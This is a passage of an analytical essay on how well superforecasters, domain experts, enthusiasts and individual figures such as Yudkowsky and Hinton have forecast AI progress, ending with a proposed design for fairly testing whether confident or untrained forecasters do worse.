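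Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because better language models probably contributed to all of them. The misses in the table may be closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If one common cause had decided all the results, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

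Across all 38 questions, the specialists' lead disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Members of the public did much worse, even though the sample was well educated. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The tournament's participants had spent months on the subject, and the public sample presumably had not, so effort may account for some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that specialists know something useful about the near future of their fields.

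Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and the rules do well on both. The no-change rule would, however, have predicted AI's performance at the mathematical olympiad poorly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

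### Knowledge or optimism?

The AI results may not show that specialists understood the technology better, because domain experts did worse than superforecasters on two similar questions about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

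On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' when a technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it advanced slowly. Someone who was optimistic about AI and hydrogen but knew nothing about either would show the same pattern.

Such a pattern can easily be mistaken for insight. Suppose three out of ten inventions arrive on time. A cautious group gives each invention a 20% chance and a hopeful group gives each a 40% chance, and neither group can tell which ones will arrive. On the three that do, the hopeful group has a much better Brier score, 0.36 against 0.64. Over all ten, both groups score exactly 0.22. Anyone who looked only at the inventions that arrived would wrongly conclude that the hopeful group knew more.

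General optimism is only one possible explanation. The AI specialists and the climate specialists were mostly different people, so the results do not show that any one person was too hopeful about everything. Each field may attract people who are hopeful about it, as AI Impacts suggests. Or the AI specialists may have had real knowledge, while the climate specialists may have misjudged what governments and investors would pay for.

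The clearest way to separate these explanations would be to see how AI specialists forecast hydrogen and how climate specialists forecast AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* comes close to this test. It found that AI specialists generally expected certain AI capabilities somewhat sooner than the other participants, who included specialists in different fields. This suggests that the difference came from something specific to AI specialists, but that could be enthusiasm for their subject as easily as knowledge of it.

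Specialists can also be too pessimistic. In Meng, Way and colleagues' comparison of energy forecasts, specialists mostly expected technologies to stay more expensive than they did. The AI specialists in the tournament also underestimated progress, though by less than the superforecasters did.

An earlier contest on very similar questions produced the opposite ranking, with specialists further off than skilled generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this contest and the one before it, both organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. In the first, in 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and progress was faster than they expected. In the second, covering 2023, they again underestimated progress, but machine-learning experts underestimated it even more.

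The difference may lie in who the specialists were. People who join a tournament about existential risk probably take rapid AI progress more seriously than the average machine-learning researcher does. If so, whether specialists or generalists forecast AI better in a given study depends partly on how the specialists were recruited.

### Does short-term accuracy settle the long-term dispute?

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they could not. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants who worried a great deal about AI were about as accurate as those who worried little.

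Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants in the same tournament who strongly believed in the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result.

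This fits a common suspicion about futurists, that a person can make sensible forecasts for next year and much bolder ones for 2100, when nobody will correct them in time. It also means that a good short-term record does not prove the bolder forecasts right, and that an extreme forecast about 2100 does not show that someone forecasts poorly in general.

Short-term forecasting skill might not carry over to forecasts of human-level AI, partly because the two may involve different kinds of progress. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Managers can often estimate roughly how long a large project will take if they are not too closely involved in it, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Test scores over the next two years may depend mostly on grind. Forecasters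 disagree about whether human-level AI does too, and a record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't settle that question.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began collecting monthly forecasts from specialists, superforecasters and the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel (LEAP), which includes 339 experts, such as computer scientists, economists and technologists. LEAP is due to run for three years, so most of its questions are still open. Early results again suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress.

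One survey question covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

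A reader's comment under that article makes the jump look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. When the panel answered, the four best systems had each solved just one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those systems combined. The median forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was clearly too low, but a gap of three problems on one test is weak evidence about AI progress as a whole.

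Results should exceed even a good median forecast half the time, so a miss like this one does not show overprecision. Repeated misses on the same side show a bias, but the panel's record is still too short to measure its size.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the record at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and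 close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Some participants may have answered after METR published that result, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. Because the question is about the year's longest task, the answer can only go up.

The panel also forecast when AI would handle eight-hour tasks at the same reliability. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the public's forecast looks the most likely to be badly wrong, although the trend could stall.

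In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did. In the late 2025 survey, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected the eight-hour milestone sooner than experts did. They also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI (2047 versus 2050), under a demanding definition that requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

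Superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts or the public did. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. In the Good Judgment Project, people who revised their forecasts often tended to be more accurate, but nobody will know before 2040 whether the superforecasters were right to revise this much.

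Some of the panel's results depend heavily on how the Forecasting Research Institute worded its questions. One question described scenarios for AI progress and asked participants to predict what the panel itself would later judge, which is not the same as the probability that a scenario will happen. In the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers thanked it for revising its report after critics explained the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slowest scenario assumed fast progress. It compares that scenario with the forecast of a financial analyst, an optimist by Wall Street standards, who expected a household robot to take about another decade. If the options leave out slow progress, participants who expect it cannot choose an answer that matches their view.

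### Forecasting when AI will forecast well

Superforecasters have a personal stake in one of these questions, which is when AI will match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, compares AI systems with people at predicting real events.

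LEAP also asked its superforecasters when AI would beat their score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, objects to calling these answers "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) and argues that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary.

In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. If that is correct, Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the scores mean. On some questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. Copying that price would have beaten 442 of the 527 forecasters, human and machine, tested by August, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Matching superforecasters on those questions may therefore take little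 forecasting skill.

### Enthusiasts also miss in both directions

If specialists and superforecasters have been too cautious about AI, a reader might look to the people who expect the most. Some 421 of them, mostly followers of a newsletter on AI, forecast the events of 2025 around the start of that year. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

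| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
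| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group forecast benchmark results well. Two of their forecasts were nearly exact, and the rest were a mix of too high and too low. They were worse at predicting what AI would do outside the laboratory. They expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did, and expected three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did.

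The most surprising error was that respondents underestimated revenue, because they were unusually hopeful about AI. They did so partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when a better figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the better figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to 4.8 times its earlier level. Extending the recent trend would also have produced too low a forecast.

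People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the tournament, too, bold long-run views were not associated with poor short-run accuracy.

These results don't show that enthusiasts forecast better than superforecasters. The enthusiasts forecast one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three. The enthusiasts also answered after ChatGPT and its successors had been surprising people for two years. No superforecasters or members of the public answered the same questions alongside them.

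*AI 2027*, the best-known bold forecast of the same period, is a scenario published in 2025 that describes how automated AI research could lead to a surge in what AI can do. A grading in February 2026, updated in July, found that reality was behind the scenario's schedule. The benchmark surprises therefore don't mean that the most aggressive forecast is always the safest.

A scenario describes one course of events in detail, and its writers need not think that course the most likely, so the detail in this one doesn't show that its writers were overprecise. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031. Grading every dated event in the scenario as a 100% forecast would be the same mistake as reading every futurist's "will" that way.

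### When caution is overconfident

The olympiad forecasts were too sure that something would not happen, whereas futurists are usually criticized for being too sure that something will. A 2.3% forecast is as confident as a 97.7% forecast, and each gets the same Brier score, about 0.95, if it is wrong. But such a low forecast, like Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, is easily mistaken for scientific caution.

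One such failure does not prove overconfidence, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the three other AI results, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. They had the best general calibration record of any group researchers could find. Their training in starting from base rates may have hurt them here, because machines had never won such a medal and progress on hard benchmarks had often been slow. This is a guess that the published results do not test.

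Surveys suggest that AI researchers were also too cautious and later revised their forecasts sharply. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that between two surveys held a year apart, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Anyone who had treated the earlier medians as firm expert knowledge would have been too sure, though a large revision is not in itself a fault.

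The 69-year gap between those two dates is another reason not to treat either as firm, since a machine that can do every task better than people would seem able to automate nearly all work in less time than that, even with slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the median by 10 to 15 years. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

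None of these long-range forecasts has been tested. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can measure whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated. So far, this applies equally to specialists who think AGI is at least fifty years away and self-taught futurists who expect it within ten.

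## What can one confident, self-taught forecaster's record show?

Critics often say that Eliezer Yudkowsky sounds too sure and lacks formal training. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan writes that Yudkowsky never attended college and finds "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing, though Horgan counts it as part of the charm. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger from misaligned AI, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. By 2022 he was saying publicly that such AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Nobody can score that forecast yet, so people debating how far to trust him have turned to his earlier ones.

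### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, takes the risk seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him.

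Garfinkel considers two of Yudkowsky's predictions fairly clear failures. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but the team built no such AI.

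Garfinkel calls his next examples "somewhat disputable". The main one comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite its own code and quickly become far more capable. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on "content", which Garfinkel equates with data. AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of both, so Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits events better. That counts against Yudkowsky's small-team scenario, but it doesn't settle whether AI will at some point improve very suddenly. But Hanson also praised CYC, a project to build AI from hand-written facts, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

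One figure from the debate makes Yudkowsky look more extreme than he was. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson had suggested that number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI had developed nanotechnology. He also said that reaching the critical point would take some years. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and rightly says that even ten orders of magnitude, with a delay, would be an extreme prediction.

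The remaining disputable examples are errors only if Yudkowsky's arguments were weaker than he thought. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's case for AI danger in the early 2010s had important gaps, although Yudkowsky treated it as close to decisive and recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky later relied too much on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave.

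### What a cherry-picked list can show

Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought a selective list was fair because many people greatly respect Yudkowsky, who often draws attention to his own successful predictions. Some admirers credit Yudkowsky with an exceptionally good record, and two failed predictions about the technologies he was devoting his career to are evidence against that. But the list can't show how often he is wrong, because Garfinkel did not count Yudkowsky's other predictions.

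After a long online discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. He had been reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of worries about AI. He came to think that some dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he picked the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that they might well be a biased sample.

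He conceded that he should have explained this in the original post and had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He also said he might drop the example about coherence arguments, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it. But he still believes the record suggests "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

### His youth and his own account

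One commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also said that the old belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. That resemblance makes the example relevant, but the example is still weak evidence about Yudkowsky now, because he is more than twenty years older and has had time to learn from it.

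Yudkowsky has discussed his early forecasts in an essay that quotes another of his estimates from 1999, which put self-improving AI at 2020 and "nanowar, before 2015". He argues that almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts then, and that it is unreasonable to judge a nineteen-year-old by later standards. He also thinks being wrong in a way he could notice was better than protecting himself with a very wide range of dates.

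According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky has also disavowed all his work from before 2003. Garfinkel finds this insufficient because the main mistake Yudkowsky discusses is failing to see how hard and important it would be to make AI safe. Garfinkel knew of no public writing in which Yudkowsky took his forecasting errors into account. The dialogue partly answers this complaint, since it contains an admission that the dates were wrong, but it includes little about how his present forecasts differ.

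He later became much less willing to give dates. He told Horgan that there is no graph of progress towards AI capable of strong self-improvement, so nobody can know whether such AI is near or far away. He said that this ignorance implies a wide range of possible dates. This is more cautious than "no later than 2010", but it is also harder to score.

### Is being early the same as being reliable?

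The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Garfinkel, credited Yudkowsky with working out many of the arguments about AI danger before others took them seriously. Ngo wrote that in a new field, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that people with cleaner records usually have them because they never made big claims.

Garfinkel agrees that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but says that originality doesn't make his probabilities accurate. The first person to take an idea seriously may be attached to it, and may have been early only because he was too confident. The forecasters in Denrell's studies who correctly predicted rare events had a similar problem.

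Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident, but he and Garfinkel disagree about how readers should respond. Ngo would first correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general view of AI a lot of weight. He argues that most decisions depend more on identifying the right considerations than on exact probabilities, so being off by a factor of two seldom matters.

Another commenter replied that the errors could be far larger than that. He guessed that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from AI at something like 99.99%. If that were right, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone would make a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others. With a 50% chance of doom, it would make a difference in half of all futures and so be worth 5,000 times as much. The size of the correction therefore matters much more to a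 funder choosing between dangers than to someone deciding whether to read Yudkowsky's arguments.

### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be smoother, looked for predictions they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The forecast on the site Metaculus for a similar achievement by 2025 was then about 8%. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, looked through ten years of problems, found them easier for a machine than he had expected, and moved to 8%.

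Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published his and Yudkowsky's forecasts and explained in advance how he would react to the result. He later said he would treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that one of its systems had officially reached the gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced the same score for one of its systems. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed that the forecast had come true. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's 16% was closer than Christiano's 8%, and closer than the 2.3% from superforecasters and 8.6% from domain experts in the 2022 tournament.

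A likelihood ratio shows how much this result should change a reader's mind. It is the probability that one view gave to the result, divided by the probability that the other view gave to it:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2; no gold: (1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.91.

The reader multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose she is sure that either Yudkowsky's or Christiano's general view of AI is the better guide, and gives Yudkowsky's a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A gold medal raises those odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

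| Chance that Yudkowsky's view is the better guide, before the result | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Christiano did the same calculation in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would earn one bit if there was a gold medal, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if there was none. Moving a reader from 10% to 90% requires multiplying her odds by 81, which would take seven independent results worth one bit each.

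Even a doubling is probably too much. Christiano described the question as mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. When a commenter objected to giving Yudkowsky twice the weight after a single result, Christiano agreed that neither man had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the two forecasts had nothing to do with the men's wider views of AI, and that in that case both views implied a 12% chance of gold. The ratio then falls to

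(0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.12) / (0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.12) = 0.13 / 0.11 ≈ 1.18,

and a reader who started at 50% should move only to 54%.

The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was so hard that no system solved it. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many easy or medium problems. Christiano had written beforehand that he would update less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, and both happened.

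But Epoch AI was asking what the medals added to what people already knew in the summer of 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, so it makes little difference to judging those forecasts whether AI reached this level at the olympiad or a few months earlier.

### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the world's leading AI scientists, has the kind of training that critics say Yudkowsky lacks. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on machine learning. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* quotes him at greater length, calling it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

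*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that radiologists were still in high demand nine years later. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of staff. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital that uses AI in radiology, had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years.

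AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told Lohr he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. Limiting the claim to image analysis reasonably clarifies what he thought software would do better, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if software could replace most of their work. Being right about the direction also doesn't help a student who gave up radiology in 2016.

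Hinton's training was in AI, but his forecast was also about medicine. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, says the people making such predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Calling Hinton an expert without saying in which field hides this gap, as it does for a physicist who writes about biotechnology.

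Hinton's single remark about radiology is weak evidence for judging AI scientists. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology differs from other jobs in ways that make it a poor guide to them, and that offhand remarks by machine-learning researchers are not reliable economic forecasts. People also remember Hinton's remark because it failed, so it is as much a selected example as those on Garfinkel's list.

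### Errors, tone and credentials

Yudkowsky objects to judging forecasts by the people who make them. When Horgan suggested that hopes of superhuman AI were escapist, Yudkowsky answered, "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people. This never works." He has a point, because whether an AI can rapidly improve itself doesn't depend on anyone's character. But a reader who can't assess the technical arguments still has to decide how much to trust the person making them, and that person's past forecasts are evidence.

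His early errors are a reason to discount his present certainty somewhat, because they concerned the same kind of question, a powerful new technology that would soon either transform the world or destroy it. But the record doesn't show how large the discount should be. It consists mainly of two failures from around the age of twenty, both selected by a critic, and one later forecast that was closer than his rival's. A reader who decides that "almost certain" is too high would have to look at the arguments to tell whether the right figure is 70% or 5%.

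His tone is much weaker evidence of overconfidence. He called the nanotechnology forecast "my own guess", and his 2001 forecast allowed a range of fifteen years. Both look overprecise because of the dates he gave, although he attached no probability to either. In the olympiad exchange, he gave a probability of 16% and remarked that "the Future isn't that easy to predict". Ngo suggests that tone can also mislead because some people publish the probability that their own reasoning supports, while others first adjust it towards what other people think. The first group will sound more extreme, even if both groups would make the same bets.

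The record doesn't support inferring that a forecaster is wrong because he lacks credentials. Garfinkel does not use Yudkowsky's lack of a degree as evidence, and thinks that some people dismiss Yudkowsky too readily because of it. Hinton had formal training and still made a confident forecast that failed. Christiano had taken part in the 2008 olympiad and studied the past problems, yet his forecast was further off than Yudkowsky's. These few cases can't show, however, that training makes no difference. A computing degree might have taught Yudkowsky enough to avoid his 2001 forecast, but Herbert Simon knew AI as well as anyone in 1960 and still overestimated what it would be able to do within twenty-five years.

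## How would one test the claim fairly?

A fair test of whether confident or untrained people forecast worse needs at least 200 or so forecasters, chosen by a rule that ignores how well they did, and raters who judge their traits without knowing their results. Well-known records like Yudkowsky's and Hinton's are too few to answer the question. The forecasting tournaments had enough people but asked mostly about the next year or so. Luu and Arb graded forecasts about technology, but only those of a few famous men.

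### Choosing the forecasters

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a 2011 study by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, used a suitable rule to select political pundits, choosing them for their exposure rather than their accuracy. It checked 472 predictions by 26 people who wrote columns in major newspapers or appeared on the three main American Sunday news shows between September 2007 and December 2008. Hamilton College summarised the result under the title *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*. The result applies to prominent pundits and is weak evidence about unknown ones.

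For technology, a researcher could take every book that a large library catalogued under "technological forecasting" between 1995 and 2005. Publishers may prefer authors who sound sure, so she should add conference talks and posts from futurist mailing lists. She should also record how well known each person was at the time, to check whether confident people make worse forecasts in general or only among the famous.

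A purely random draw would probably include few people with subject knowledge but no degree, the group that earlier studies left out. If 20 of 200 forecasters belonged to this group, comparing them with the other 180 would be about as informative as comparing two groups of 36. A better design would sort the candidates by credential and subject knowledge, then draw similar numbers at random from each group.

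### Collecting the predictions

The next step is to extract every dated, checkable prediction that these people published in a fixed period. The researcher has to work from the original texts, because people are more likely to quote predictions about things that later became important. A 1995 prediction about the web is easier to find today than one about a gadget that never sold. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of AI forecasters, where people write questions about the past already knowing what happened. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, for example, so a question-writer who works from later news will ask too few questions about failed companies.

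The researcher should write the grading rules before reading the predictions. The rules should cover predictions that come true late, statements that something "may" happen, sentences that join several claims, and conditional predictions. For example, "Fusion power will be cheap by 2040 if governments double their spending" is testable only if governments do double it. Donaldson and colleagues found that whether a prediction was conditional affected its accuracy, so the study should record which predictions are conditional.

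The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is easy to test because each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later. Of the 69 predictions it has graded from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But the people who made the predictions also graded them, and Kurzweil's self-graded 86% shows why a fair study needs outside graders.

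### Who should judge what

Raters who know that a prediction failed may decide that its author sounded arrogant or knew little. The study therefore needs separate groups of raters, each with only the information its task requires:

| Task | What the raters see | What the study hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Code credentials and forecasting training | The person's CV up to the date of the forecast | Predictions and outcomes |
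| Judge subject knowledge | Earlier technical writing, without the name | Degrees, predictions and outcomes |
| Judge expressed certainty | The original passage, without the name | Training and outcomes |
| Judge difficulty | A neutral paraphrase and documents from the time | Name, training and outcomes |
| Judge outcomes | A neutral paraphrase and later records | Name, training and original wording |

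Hiding how old predictions turned out works only partly, because raters already know some of the outcomes, such as whether people live on the Moon. The cleanest method is to rate new predictions and wait for the results. For old ones, the researcher can ask raters whether they recognised the passage or knew the outcome, then check whether the results change when she leaves out the ratings from those who did.

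The test should account for how hard each prediction was, because Caplan mostly bet on things staying the same while O'Neill predicted cities in space. Raters should estimate what chance informed people would have given each prediction when it appeared, using surveys, trade journals and other forecasts from that year. A forecaster's main score can be the share of his predictions that came true minus the share that informed people would have expected. Someone who gets 30% right scores +10 percentage points if informed people gave his predictions a 20% chance on average. Someone who gets 95% right scores zero if informed people gave his predictions a 95% chance on average. This score doesn't depend on how sure the forecaster sounded, so overconfident forecasters don't score worse by definition.

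Where forecasters stated probabilities, the researcher can compare Brier scores directly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the Good Judgment Project and compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question. About 43% of forecasts beat that median, 48% did worse and 9% tied.

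A fair test should also compare each prediction with two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". A forecaster's contemporaries can all be wrong, so outperforming them doesn't add much if extending the trend would have been at least as accurate.

### How far to trust the ratings

Karvetski and colleagues also provide a rare large-scale test of rating certainty from text. They had a language model look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 of forecasters' written explanations. In the formula that best predicted the accuracy of single forecasts, a pattern called "Extreme Confidence" had the largest negative weight. But "Inevitable or Impossible", which also sounds like a sign of certainty, had a positive weight. A futurist study should therefore not assume that all kinds of confident language relate to accuracy in the same way.

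That result also has a weakness that the futurist study could avoid. The model's input included the forecaster's probability as well as the explanation, so it may have given high confidence ratings partly because the probability was extreme, and extreme probabilities also risk a very bad Brier score.

Human raters are unreliable too. When tournament forecasters rated how useful other people's explanations were, two raters' scores correlated at only .33 on average. They favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy, and they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence. Raters in a futurist study should therefore answer narrow questions, such as "What probability does this writer seem to have in mind?" or "How many technical errors does this passage contain?"

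Averaging several raters helps. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. If one rater agrees with another at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

At r = .33, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of about .5, rising to about .71 with five raters and .8 with eight. Raters may agree more or less about certainty than about usefulness, so the researcher should measure agreement in a pilot study before deciding how many raters to hire.

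### Can language models do the work?

Grading hundreds of futurists by hand would be slow. Arb's study of three writers took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the texts. At that rate, 200 forecasters would take one person about ten years, although the work could go faster because most would have published less than Clarke.

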